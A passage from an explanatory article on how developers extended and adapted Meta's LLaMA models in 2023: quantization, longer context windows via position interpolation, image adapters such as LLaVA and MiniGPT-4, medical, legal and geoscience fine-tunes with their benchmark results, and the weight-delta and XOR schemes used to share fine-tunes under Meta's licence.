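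Quantizing to 4 bits let a person with one 24 GB card move from the 7B model at 16 bits to the 33B. That gained them more than 20 points on MMLU, before a small loss from quantization, although Meta's models had not improved. The gain expanded what an ordinary person could do with the leaked files, but it doesn't show that derivatives went beyond Meta's tests, because Meta had already tested the 33B model.

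Low prices can also improve models indirectly, because people try more things. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for their study, including many at 33B and 65B that they could not have afforded to tune with ordinary fine-tuning. More attempts make it more likely that somebody finds a better dataset or recipe, though the improvement then comes from that dataset or recipe rather than from the cheaper training itself.

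### What is still in use in 2026

llama.cpp has outlasted the model it was written for. It now runs many other families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, can share the work between the processor and a graphics card, and is the core of popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. GGUF, the file format its developers introduced in August 2023, has become common enough that Meta published a GGUF edition of Muse Glimmer. In February 2026, the company behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face.

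*GPTQ-for-LLaMa* did not last as well, and its developer later told users in its notes to switch to a successor, AutoGPTQ. The GPTQ algorithm is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *G²PTQ* (2026). *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) uses a descendant of GPTQ and still tests the original LLaMA 7B, among other models. It also cuts the numbers passed between layers to 4 bits, which is harder than compressing the weights alone.

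Storing weights as four-bit numbers in small blocks is still common, and it still makes a model's predictions worse. In *AAAC* (2026), plain rounding in blocks of 16 raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on web text from 9.50 to 10.21, while a new method raised it only to 9.84. In October 2025, after Meta had released three more generations of Llama, Abdulla and colleagues still listed LoRA and QLoRA among the main methods for fine-tuning Llama models.

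## How LLaMA was extended to longer texts and images

Quantization and LoRA reduced the computing resources LLaMA needed, but the model could still take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 English words, and could not process images. Meta therefore had not tested it on long documents or images. By the end of June 2023, developers had raised the token limit to as much as 32,768 and had connected LLaMA to existing image models.

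### Why LLaMA fails beyond 2,048 tokens

LLaMA predicts the next token by scoring how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. This attention score depends on the two tokens' content and how far apart they are. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) accounts for the distance. It splits the numbers representing each token into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the two tokens' rotations, so positions 100 and 110 are treated the same way as positions 1,100 and 1,110.

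In LLaMA 7B, each comparison uses 64 pairs, numbered from j = 0 to 63, which turn at different speeds. For two tokens s positions apart, the score is

a(s) = Σ [Aⱼ cos(sθⱼ) + Bⱼ sin(sθⱼ)], with θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/128)

Here Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on the content of the two tokens, and θⱼ is the angle by which pair j turns per position. The fastest pair turns 57 degrees per position, while the slowest turns less than 14 degrees over all 2,048 positions, so training included no larger angles for the slowest pair.

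Training kept the attention scores reasonable for distances up to 2,048 tokens but didn't control them beyond that. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, illustrated the danger by fitting a curve of this form to random points. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the range but exceeded 8,000 outside it. Because the model divides a fixed amount of attention among all tokens, a few tokens with enormous scores can take nearly all of it. This is why LLaMA, given a question at position 3,000, can't use even a fact at position 2,900, let alone one at the start of the text.

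### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Meta, avoided unseen positions by squeezing the long text into the old range. If L is the old maximum length and L′ the new one, multiplying every position m by L / L′ brings the last position back to L:

new position = m × L / L′

For a window of 8,192 tokens, the factor is 2,048 / 8,192, or one quarter. Position 6,000 becomes 1,500, and the next token is at 1,500.25. LLaMA had never trained on fractional positions, but sines and cosines are smooth, so a score between two familiar distances must be close to the scores at those distances. Chen and colleagues calculated a worst-case limit about 600 times smaller than the one for unseen distances. That compares theoretical limits, not measured errors, but measurements also favoured interpolation. On a collection of books, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 with its normal window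 and more than 1,000 with 8,192 tokens. Interpolation alone reduced the perplexity at 8,192 tokens to 16.10.

The model still needed further training to handle neighbouring tokens a quarter of a step apart. After 200 steps on long texts, perplexity had fallen to 7.12, and after 1,000 steps to 6.95. The full run used 32 A100s and about 524 million tokens, 0.05% of the tokens used to train the 7B model originally. The choice of texts made little difference, which suggests that the model was adjusting to the new spacing and not acquiring knowledge. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of training on long texts extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens.

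Shortly before publishing, Chen and colleagues learned that a hobbyist, kaiokendev, had found the same method. kaiokendev's SuperHOT was a LoRA adapter for the 13B model, intended for "not safe for work" writing. kaiokendev's *superhot-13b-8k-no-rlhf-test* includes the 17.6 MB adapter and a 2.5 kB program that rescales the positions. According to the model card, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, kaiokendev trained the adapter on sequences of 4,000 tokens, found it worked up to 6,000, and assumed it would reach 8,000.

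On 29 June, LMSYS Org, the group behind Vicuna, released LongChat, described in *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023). The group divided positions by 8 to extend the context length to 16,384 tokens, then fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations from Vicuna's dataset. Fine-tuning the 7B version on 80,000 conversations cost about $300, and fine-tuning the 13B version on 18,000 cost about $700.

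### Accepting a long text and using it

A model may write fluently after a long prompt while ignoring most of it. Low perplexity doesn't rule this out, because the last few sentences are usually enough to predict the next word fairly well. Chen and colleagues therefore hid a random five-digit number among repetitions of sentences like "The grass is green" and asked for it at the end. After 200 training steps, the interpolated 7B and 33B models passed at every distance tested, up to 32,768 tokens for the 7B. But passing required only two correct answers out of ten. Guessing would almost never achieve that, so the models could retrieve the number, but the result doesn't show that they did so reliably.

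LMSYS Org tested LongChat 13B on two tasks closer to real use. In the easier one, the model had to name the first topic of a long conversation, and it did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo. In the harder one, it had to give the number on one named line among hundreds of similar lines. LongChat stayed close to GPT-3.5-turbo up to 12,000 tokens but became less accurate towards 16,000. The untuned LLaMA was always correct below 2,000 tokens but almost never correct beyond that. These scores exclude replies that failed to follow the instructions, such as those that promised the number but didn't give it, so a user would have seen more failures.

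A model's advertised context window could be much longer than the length it handled reliably. MPT-7B-storywriter, a model from another family, had a claimed limit of 84,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens it named the first topic in its input only about half the time.

Finding a number is also easier than reasoning about a document. *💯-LongBench* (2025) criticizes hidden-number tests because the target has nothing to do with the text around it. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, LongChat 13B scored 0.286 for overlap with the reference answers, against 0.220 for Vicuna 13B and 0.356 for GPT-4. The longer window closed about half of the gap between Vicuna and GPT-4. In *L-Eval* (July 2023), An, Gong and colleagues likewise judged that open models were still at an early stage, while GPT-4 and Claude largely kept their reasoning ability over long texts.

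The extension also made LLaMA slightly worse at short tasks. These are Chen and colleagues' results for the 7B model, in percent:

| Test | Original, 2,048 tokens | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 76.1 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| RACE-middle (school reading tests) | 55.7 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 50.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 78.9 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
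| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 69.6 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 66.9 |

The losses grow with the window, probably because tighter spacing makes it harder to tell neighbouring words apart. Scores fell most on BoolQ, although with a different set of training texts the loss at 8,192 tokens was only 0.6 points. A user who needs 8,000 tokens would therefore do better with a model extended to 8,192 than with one extended to 32,768.

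Long inputs also take memory. LLaMA 7B stores about half a megabyte of intermediate results per token at 16-bit precision, so 16,384 tokens take 8.6 GB, more than twice the size of the model's 4-bit weights.

Later methods slowed different pairs by different amounts. YaRN mixes two kinds of rescaling in proportions that vary from pair to pair, according to *PoSE* (2023). The *YaRN* paper reports better results than earlier techniques with a tenth of the training tokens.

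### Connecting an image encoder

An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, many of which describe small patches of it. A language model also represents each token as a list of numbers, so in principle it can process image patches as if they were words. The encoder's lists differ from the model's in length and meaning, so a projection, which is a matrix of trained weights, converts them into the kind the model uses. In April 2023, two groups used this approach to connect Vicuna to existing encoders.

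*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which uses a projection layer to connect Vicuna to CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers first froze both models and trained only the projection layer on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the layer and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about images.

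GPT-4 wrote the answers in those examples from captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, without seeing the images. For a photo of people loading a car, the captions mentioned luggage and an underground garage, and GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges the people faced and a long answer to it. This made good use of a text-only model, but GPT-4 could also add plausible details that the photo might not support.

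*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained even less. It combined Vicuna with the image components of BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, and kept both frozen throughout, training only the projection between them. Despite its name, it contains nothing from GPT-4. After training on about five million captioned images, the model often repeated itself or broke off. The team had it describe 5,000 images, used ChatGPT to clean up the text, checked the results by hand and kept about 3,500. Seven more minutes of training on these descriptions reduced failures from 35% to 2% for detailed descriptions and from 32% to 1% for poems.

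*LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, March 2023) froze the untuned LLaMA 7B and added ten trainable vectors, called prompts, to each of the top 30 layers, 1.2 million numbers in all. A gate that starts at zero multiplies the prompts' influence, so the model initially behaves exactly like LLaMA, and training gradually lets the prompts take effect. For images, a small projection condenses CLIP's output into a single vector, which is added to every prompt. LLaVA, by contrast, gives the language model a whole sequence of image tokens, which preserves more information about separate parts of the picture.

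| Model | What the developers trained | Training data | GPU-hours on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter | Prompts, gates and a projection | 52,000 Alpaca examples for text; image questions or captions for vision | 8 or less for the text version |
| LLaVA | Projection, then projection and Vicuna | 595,000 captions, 158,000 examples | Up to 112 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Projection only | 5 million captions, 3,500 descriptions | About 40 |

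At $2 per GPU-hour, the larger LLaVA training run would have cost at most $224, excluding the cost of using GPT-4 to prepare the data. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training only LLaVA's projection was enough for the chat demonstration, though this training took longer.

### Scores and invented objects

In LLaVA's best-known result, its answers to 90 questions about 30 images earned 85.1% of the score given to GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was also the judge, and in both roles it worked from written information without seeing the images. On a harder set of 60 questions, LLaVA scored 67.3% and BLIP-2 scored 38.1%.

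ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice school science questions. LLaVA got 90.9% right after training on similar questions, and LLaMA-Adapter got 85.2%. But GPT-4 scored 82.7% without the pictures, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can use images. LLaMA-Adapter provides a better comparison because its developers also tested a text-only version. Adding images raised its accuracy on picture questions from 70.4% to 80.3%. But accuracy also rose from 83.1% to 86.9% on questions with no picture or accompanying text, so some of the gain on picture questions probably came from something other than using the pictures.

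All of these models could describe things that weren't there. MiniGPT-4 reported white tablecloths in a photo that had none. LLaVA wrongly confirmed that a refrigerator containing yogurt and strawberries held strawberry yogurt. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of objects mentioned in a description that were absent from the image. For MiniGPT-4, the share was 7.2% when they asked for a short description and 9.6% for a long one. BLIP-2's share was 1.3%, but its descriptions averaged six or seven words, which left little room for mistakes. A language model that has learned which things usually go together can easily add an object because it fits the scene.

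### What LLaMA and the attached parts contributed

Position interpolation let LLaMA handle longer texts without adding components or weights. LLaMA could already find information in short texts, and 200 training steps were enough for it to do the same in longer ones.

The clearest evidence of the language model's role in image tasks comes from comparing MiniGPT-4 with BLIP-2, which used the same image components but a different language model. Zhu and colleagues asked both models to explain memes and write recipes, advertisements and poems based on 100 pictures. Human raters accepted 65 of MiniGPT-4's answers and five of BLIP-2's. When the team fine-tuned BLIP-2 on the same 3,500 image descriptions as MiniGPT-4, it still gave short replies and couldn't explain memes. MiniGPT-4's advantage must therefore have come largely from its language model, Vicuna, which could already write recipes and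 poems and needed only information about what was in the picture.

MiniGPT-4 did worse on ordinary questions about images. It scored 58.2% on A-OKVQA and 32.2% on GQA, two standard tests, while BLIP-2, which was trained on 129 million captioned images, scored 80.2% and 42.4%. MiniGPT-4's stronger language model did not make up for having less training in connecting images with text. LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photo although he never appeared in its training images. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP's earlier training data probably included him.

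A score for one of these image models therefore measures the language model and the vision components together, and much of the visual ability was already publicly available in CLIP and BLIP-2. LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, uses a Vicuna model tuned from Llama 2, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), so its results are not evidence about LLaMA 1. The original LLaVA may not have depended on the leak, since Liu and colleagues thanked Meta's LLaMA team for giving them access to the models.

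## Fine-tunes for medicine, law and the sciences

Hospitals have good reason not to send patient records to an outside company, and they don't have to if the model runs on their own computers. Han, Adams and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *MedAlpaca* for building medical models from LLaMA. Other teams built LLaMA models for law and geoscience. Meta had tested LLaMA's professional knowledge mainly with MMLU, which includes some medicine and law, so the specialist models could in principle go well beyond what Meta had measured.

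### Training on a field's texts or on its questions

Continued pretraining trains the model further, using the same method as Meta's original training, on texts from one field, such as medical textbooks. Instruction tuning works as it did for Alpaca, but with questions and answers from that field.

Continued pretraining can add facts and vocabulary, but it needs far more text. *K2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) built a geoscience model by training LLaMA 7B on 5.5 billion tokens, which took 214 hours on four A100s, or about $1,700 at $2 per GPU-hour. Instruction tuning then took 23 hours on one gaming card. *PMC-LLaMA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a 13B medical model with five passes through 4 billion tokens of textbooks, which supplied three quarters of its training text. This implies about 27 billion training tokens, which would cost roughly $7,200 at the same GPU price and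 the speed of Meta's original training.

To keep the model from losing general skills, Wu and colleagues took a twentieth of each batch from general text.

The extra cost makes most sense when the original training data contained little from the field, as with Chinese law. If the base model already has much of the knowledge, which is closer to the situation for medicine in English, training on questions and answers may be enough to make that knowledge usable.

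### Three medical models

ChatDoctor appeared on 24 March 2023, three weeks after the leak. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) made it by training LLaMA 7B on Alpaca's examples and then on about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors from a consultation website. Training on the conversations took three hours on six A100 GPUs.

ChatDoctor could also look things up. It extracted keywords from a question, and a program used them to search Wikipedia or a database of diseases. The model then summarized the five best-matching passages and wrote an answer from the summaries. This let it explain a drug approved that month, which ChatGPT did not recognize. Another model given the same passages could probably have explained the drug too, so the example is weak evidence that the medical training helped.

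Li and colleagues scored ChatDoctor by comparing its answers with those of doctors on a second website, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. ChatDoctor scored 0.845 and ChatGPT 0.841. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many questions, but it is tiny, and it may only reflect that ChatDoctor learned how doctors write on such sites. The team gave no score for untuned LLaMA.

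MedAlpaca came in 7B and 13B versions, trained on more than 160,000 examples. The examples included medical students' flashcards, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten as questions and answers, and pages from a medical wiki. Another 52,475 came from Stack Exchange, but three quarters of those were from its forum on academic careers and research, which has little to do with treating patients.

The first PMC-LLaMA was a 7B model trained on 4.8 million biomedical papers. Wu and colleagues later added 30,000 textbooks to the training data, switched to the 13B LLaMA and fine-tuned the resulting model on 202 million tokens of medical questions, conversations and facts.

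Two of the teams tested several models on questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Han and colleagues used 374 questions from the USMLE self-assessment tests. Wu and colleagues used MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions with four options each. The scores below are zero-shot percentages, and the first column averages the exam's three parts.

| Model | USMLE self-assessment (Han and colleagues) | MedQA (Wu and colleagues) |
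|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20.1 | – |
| Alpaca 7B | 27.8 | – |
| ChatDoctor 7B | 17.3 | 33.9 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 33.6 | – |
| LLaMA 13B | 24.9 | – |
| Alpaca 13B | 31.1 | – |
| MedAlpaca 13B | 51.7 | 30.9 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | – | 56.4 |
| ChatGPT | – | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues put the human pass mark at 50% and an expert's score at 87%. MedAlpaca 13B passed the self-assessment but failed MedQA badly, although its training data included MedQA's practice questions. ChatDoctor scored twice as high on MedQA as on the self-assessment. The questions differed, but two tests of the same kind of knowledge should not rank two models in opposite orders, so prompts and scoring rules probably explain much of the disagreement. Each team's own model also beat the other LLaMA derivatives in that team's comparison.

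The untuned LLaMA models scored about as well as guessing would. Han and colleagues required answers in a form such as "A: Penicillin" and allowed up to five attempts. Most of the tuned models did this on the first attempt, while the LLaMA base models needed repeated prompts. The base models' scores therefore partly measure how well they followed the format, and training on Alpaca's general examples alone raised those scores by six to eight points.

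MedAlpaca's gain also depended on how the team trained it. With LoRA, the 13B version scored 25.3, almost the same as untuned LLaMA. The LoRA models had three passes through the data instead of five, and Han and colleagues thought better settings might have closed the gap.

### What remains of PMC-LLaMA's gain

PMC-LLaMA's 56.4% on MedQA is 31 points above guessing, which is roughly where untuned LLaMA 13B stood on the similar exam. But PMC-LLaMA had trained on practice questions from MedQA and two other medical benchmarks. MedQA alone supplied about 10,000. A fairer comparison gives LLaMA the same practice, and Wu and colleagues did this before adding the other parts of their method one at a time:

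| Training given to LLaMA 13B | MedQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (score from guessing) | 25.0 | – |
| Practice questions | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Medical papers and textbooks, then practice questions | 48.2 | 2.7 |
| The same, with explanations in the practice answers | 49.3 | 1.2 |
| Medical conversations added | 54.4 | 5.1 |
| Facts from a medical database added | 56.4 | 1.9 |

About 11 of the 31 points remain. The largest part of these came from the conversations, and Wu and colleagues attributed this gain to the greater variety of questions. Training the 7B model on the papers alone raised its score from 44.5 to 44.7, or two more correct answers out of 1,273.

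This comparison uses a version of LLaMA trained on the practice questions, which helps more than a few solved examples in the prompt would. Such examples would probably have produced part of the improvement, since the 13B model scored far above chance on MMLU when Meta gave it five.

Training on practice questions also explains much of PMC-LLaMA's lead over ChatGPT, which did not have that preparation. Across the three medical benchmarks, PMC-LLaMA averaged 64.4% and ChatGPT 55.0%. LLaMA 13B fine-tuned only on the practice questions averaged 57.8%, also above ChatGPT. Other derivatives had similar advantages. The developers of Clinical Camel 13B turned MedQA's data into training dialogues, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023).

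### Wrong reasoning and unsafe advice

PMC-LLaMA could choose the right answer to a multiple-choice medical question while giving a faulty explanation. In one of Wu and colleagues' published samples, a man with high blood pressure has a bicarbonate level of 33, which is above normal. The model described the level as low and referred to a dose of dexamethasone that was not in the question, but it still picked the right diagnosis. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the model was weaker in free conversation, where it suggested a rather severe disease to a patient with a minor problem under the tongue.

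ChatDoctor sometimes erred in the other direction, with too little caution. One person had felt a sharp back pain while lifting weights, now had pain when breathing, and asked whether to seek urgent care. The human doctor suspected a muscle strain but said to get immediate help if the pain significantly disturbed breathing. ChatDoctor also diagnosed a strain and recommended ibuprofen, while ChatGPT recommended urgent care. Li and colleagues judged ChatDoctor's answer closer to the doctor's. In most respects it was, but it omitted the warning about breathing, which was the doctor's most important safety advice.

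In another case, a patient with previous retinal detachments suddenly developed blurred vision. The doctor told the patient to rush to an emergency department. ChatDoctor said the problem needed prompt treatment but recommended seeing an ophthalmologist "soon". Such differences barely affect a score based on overall similarity. Li and colleagues described their model as suitable only for academic research.

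### Chinese law

LLaMA's vocabulary lacked tokens for many Chinese characters, so it encoded each of them as several bytes, which made Chinese text longer and harder to learn from. Developers can add the missing characters to the vocabulary, but the new tokens start without useful weights, so the model needs more pretraining on Chinese text to learn them.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Lawyer LLaMA*, started from Chinese-LLaMA, for which other developers had already done this general work. The team continued its training on statutes, court judgments and legal articles, mixed with some general text, and then tuned it in three stages. They tested it on 900 criminal cases, each with nine possible charges, and on true-or-false statements about marriage law from the national judicial examination. They also used SciQ, an English science test, to see how the training affected its other skills.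 The scores are percentages.

| Training so far | Criminal charges | Marriage law | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA | 18.9 | 49.7 | 89.6 |
| Legal texts | 73.6 | 53.5 | 83.3 |
| General instructions | 62.2 | 51.6 | 79.8 |
| Exam questions with explanations | 78.4 | 57.8 | 82.8 |
| Legal consultations | 79.3 | 59.1 | 81.1 |

Continued pretraining on legal texts raised the score on criminal charges by almost 55 points, by far its largest effect in any of these projects. But judgments state both the facts of a case and the charge, so the training texts closely resembled the test, and some cases may have been in both. On marriage law, for which Huang and colleagues ruled out overlap with their tuning data, the score rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 59%, which is still a poor result for someone who needs legal advice. The SciQ score probably fell because the new training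 text contained little English.

Huang and colleagues also trained one model on 850 explanations written by legal experts and another on 42,000 from ChatGPT, about a quarter of whose conclusions were wrong. Three annotators with legal training ranked the models' answers to 37 real questions about marriage, and the model trained on expert explanations did better. The test was small and covered only one topic, but the result agrees with LIMA's emphasis on careful selection of training data.

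Of the model's answers that cited a legal article, 64.8% cited one that didn't exist, and 60.2% gave a wrong title or number. The team then trained a separate program to find three relevant articles for each question and put them in the prompt, which reduced the two rates to 25.9% and 14.8%. Adding the articles to the prompt improved the citations more than training the model on the law had.

With retrieval added, the model tended to use every legal article it was given, even irrelevant ones. Asked whether a stepparent must support a stepdaughter, one version received an irrelevant article on adoption and made the duty depend on the consent of the girl's biological parents. Adding irrelevant articles to the training examples reduced the model's use of them in answers by nearly half.

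ChatLaw, a rival model from the same university, also retrieved statutes, using keywords that a separate fine-tuned model extracted from the user's question. Its base model is uncertain because Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLaw*, first named OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of LLaMA to which they had added Chinese vocabulary, and later named Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a Chinese model built on Meta's weights. If the base was OpenLLaMA, ChatLaw contains nothing from the leaked files.

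Cui and colleagues tested ChatLaw on 2,000 questions from past judicial examinations. All the models did badly, so the team published Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank players by their wins and losses. ChatLaw ranked above GPT-4, but the ranking doesn't measure how often its answers were right. The team attributed ChatLaw's lead to the large number of multiple-choice questions in its training data.

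By contrast, ChatLaw scored only 25.8 out of 100 on *LAiW* (2023), an independent benchmark of Chinese legal tasks. It averaged 58 on finding basic information, 13 on legal inference and 7 on complex applications, and scored zero on several tasks. Ziya-LLaMA, the general model that ChatLaw may have been built on, scored at least 45. Heavy training on one kind of exam question may have made ChatLaw worse at other tasks, although a zero can also mean that a model failed to answer in the required format.

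### Geoscience and biomedical papers

K2's pretraining texts included more than a million geoscience papers and part of Wikipedia. Deng and colleagues then tuned it on general instructions and on GeoSignal, a set of 39,749 geoscience examples. They scored it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, so it could not lose points for failing to follow a format.

On 182 multiple-choice questions from China's postgraduate entrance examination, translated into English, LLaMA 7B scored 21.6% and K2 scored 39.9%. Alpaca scored 31.1% with no special training in geoscience, so about half of the gain required none. Training on geoscience texts and then on general instructions gave 34.4%, and adding GeoSignal afterward raised the score to K2's 39.9%. Mixing GeoSignal with the general instructions instead gave 33.8%.

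The results were less encouraging on a larger test of 1,395 questions from American high school Advanced Placement exams, where LLaMA scored 27.6%, Alpaca 29.1% and K2 29.3%. Judging by this score, K2 learned little usable geoscience from the million papers it trained on. The better result on the smaller test also needs some caution, because GeoSignal drew partly on study websites such as Quizlet, and some of the test questions came from question-and-answer sites.

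Deng and colleagues also presented K2 as a source of research ideas. They asked it to combine the Yingcheng Formation, a body of rock in northeastern China, with Kamchatka, a peninsula in Russia. K2 wrote a fluent abstract in which Kamchatka's volcanoes had supplied the formation's debris, although the two places are more than 2,000 km apart.

PubMedQA is a set of yes-no-maybe questions about the findings of published biomedical studies. LLaMA 7B scored 73.4% after Wu and colleagues trained it on practice questions. Training it on 4.8 million biomedical papers before the practice questions lowered the score to 69.5%, and adding the textbooks to the papers raised it to 74.6%. Research papers may be an inefficient way to teach a small model because they include little explanation of the basic facts covered in textbooks.

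### Newer general models

Models with no special medical training soon rivaled the early medical models. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B scored 42.7% on MedQA, about nine points more than ChatDoctor and twelve more than MedAlpaca 13B. PMC-LLaMA still scored higher than Llama 2, partly because it had been trained on practice questions.

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) compared biomedical and general models on case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, which are less likely than standard benchmarks to resemble the training data. It concluded that the biomedical models did not seem to be better. MedAlpaca 7B and PMC-LLaMA 7B at first produced no comprehensible output with the study's prompts, and PMC-LLaMA gave valid answers only with the sampling settings its developers recommended.

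## How fine-tunes were shared under a research-only licence

Full fine-tuning changes most of LLaMA's weights only slightly, so a team that published its tuned model would be publishing something very close to Meta's files. Many developers believed the licence forbade this. In the spring of 2023, several of them instead published files that users had to combine with LLaMA's weights to get the tuned model.

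### What the licence said

Meta's licence does not clearly rule out sharing fine-tuned models, although OpenAssistant told users that because of it "it is not possible to directly distribute LLaMA-based models". The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets a licensee "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for non-commercial research, provided that anything distributed comes with a copy of the licence and an attribution notice. A university that posted a tuned model for other researchers with both documents could have argued that it was complying.

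But the licence is personal, and the licensee can't transfer or sublicense it, so somebody who downloaded the university's model would receive no rights from Meta. Licensees must not help others use the software commercially either, and a public download page is open to companies as well as researchers. Any breach ends the licence automatically. It is also unclear whether the licence applies to weights, because its definition of "Software" covers programs, algorithms and code but doesn't mention them. When Taori and colleagues announced Alpaca on 13 March, they said they had contacted Meta for guidance on releasing the model's weights.

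### Weight deltas

A weight delta is the list of differences between the tuned weights and the base weights. If a weight was 0.420 in LLaMA and 0.423 after tuning, the developer publishes 0.003. A user who already has LLaMA adds 0.003 to 0.420 and gets the tuned weight. The delta has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model.

LMSYS released the first version of Vicuna as a delta, the difference between its weights and LLaMA's, "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the notes to FastChat, its software for training and running chatbots. LMSYS warned in its *Vicuna Model Card* that the delta "cannot be used directly". Alpaca's delta followed on 13 April, a month after the team's question to Meta, according to Featherless AI's *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). Stanford told users to convert Meta's files to Hugging Face's format, download the delta and run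 a script that added the two. The European Open Source AI Index also lists a delta for CarperAI's StableVicuna. StableVicuna's developers calculated it from LLaMA 13B, so users did not have to rebuild Vicuna first.

Adding and subtracting occasionally introduces tiny rounding errors, because a 16-bit number keeps only about three significant digits. If a weight fell from 0.0100 to 0.0000123, the exact difference would be −0.0099877, which the file would store as −0.00999. Adding that to 0.0100 gives 0.00001 instead of 0.0000123. When the base and tuned weights use the same number format and the tuned one is between half and twice the base, the subtraction is exact and the user recovers the tuned weight exactly.

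### XOR files

OpenAssistant avoided rounding by comparing the files' bits instead of subtracting their numbers. The operation XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. Applying it again with the same base file reverses it:

| Step | Byte |
|---|---|
| Base | 10110010 |
| Tuned | 10010011 |
| Published (base XOR tuned) | 00100001 |
| Recovered (base XOR published) | 10010011 |

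The published byte has a 1 in the third and eighth places, where the tuned byte differs from the base. The user flips those two bits in the base byte to get the tuned byte. Doing this for every byte restores the tuned file exactly, but only if the user's base file is identical to the developer's.

If a base weight is 0.001 too high, adding a delta produces a tuned weight that is also 0.001 too high, which may not matter. XOR turns each wrong bit in the base into a wrong bit in the result, and in a standard 16-bit number, one wrong bit can reverse the weight's sign or multiply its size by 65,536. If the user's file has an extra byte near the beginning, every byte after it is combined with the wrong byte.

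### Publishing only the adapter

A developer who tuned LLaMA with LoRA could publish only the adapter, which contains none of Meta's weights. Guanaco's developers did this, and so did Eric Wang for Alpaca-LoRA. For a 7B model, an adapter of about 8 MB served the same purpose as a 13 GB delta, and the user didn't have to build a second complete set of weights. Alpaca's and Vicuna's developers couldn't do this because they had trained all the weights.

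### When the pieces did not fit

OpenAssistant's instructions show that the process could go wrong at several points. They give checksums (short codes that change if a file changes at all) for the five original LLaMA files, the 14 files that conversion should produce and the 14 files of the finished model. Users had to install exact versions of the conversion program and four other packages, since a different version could save the same weights in a slightly different file. The team had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows.

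Users also had trouble applying Vicuna's deltas, although these didn't need identical files. According to FastChat's notes, some problems with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from the way people had converted LLaMA, and the remedy was to repeat the conversion with newer software. Some users were missing a small file that defined special tokens. Vicuna 1.1 also used a different end marker from the first version and needed a newer version of FastChat. Applying the delta took about 30 GB of memory for the 7B model and 60 GB for the 13B, roughly enough for two copies of the weights. A slower mode worked in under 16 GB.

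These steps were especially wasteful for a hobbyist with one gaming card. To get a 4-bit OpenAssistant model of about 16 GB, they had to obtain 65 GB of LLaMA weights and a similar amount of XOR data, combine them and quantize the result. It was much easier to download a copy that somebody else had already assembled.

### Ready-merged copies

Such copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. A user called myaniu uploaded *Vicuna-7B*, which combined LLaMA 7B with the version 1.1 delta. The page gave its licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but the uploader had no authority to grant that licence on Meta's behalf. The page was still online in August 2024. Another user, MetaIX, uploaded 4-bit copies of OpenAssistant's 30B model and of Guanaco. Hugging Face dates the OpenAssistant copy's last update to 28 May 2023 and still listed the copy in June 2026.

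Anyone with a merged, full-precision copy of Vicuna could also recover LLaMA, apart from any rounding errors, by subtracting the published delta. In its notice, OpenAssistant referred people who could not obtain LLaMA to another upload that some users had found would work as the base. Deltas and XOR files kept Meta's weights out of the developers' own releases, but they were not much of an obstacle to a determined user.

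Meta apparently did little about the merged copies. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) says that the company stopped sending takedown requests as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them. LMSYS also stopped using deltas when it published Vicuna 1.3, still based on LLaMA 1, as complete weights in three sizes on 22 June 2023. FastChat's notes record the change but don't give a reason for it.

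Llama 2 removed the problem for new models a month later. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* expressly allows people to modify the model and distribute the result, provided they include the agreement and a notice. Meta may have continued some enforcement, however. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc*, a second-hand report, says a project called Heretic removed its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf.

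### Does copyright protect weights?

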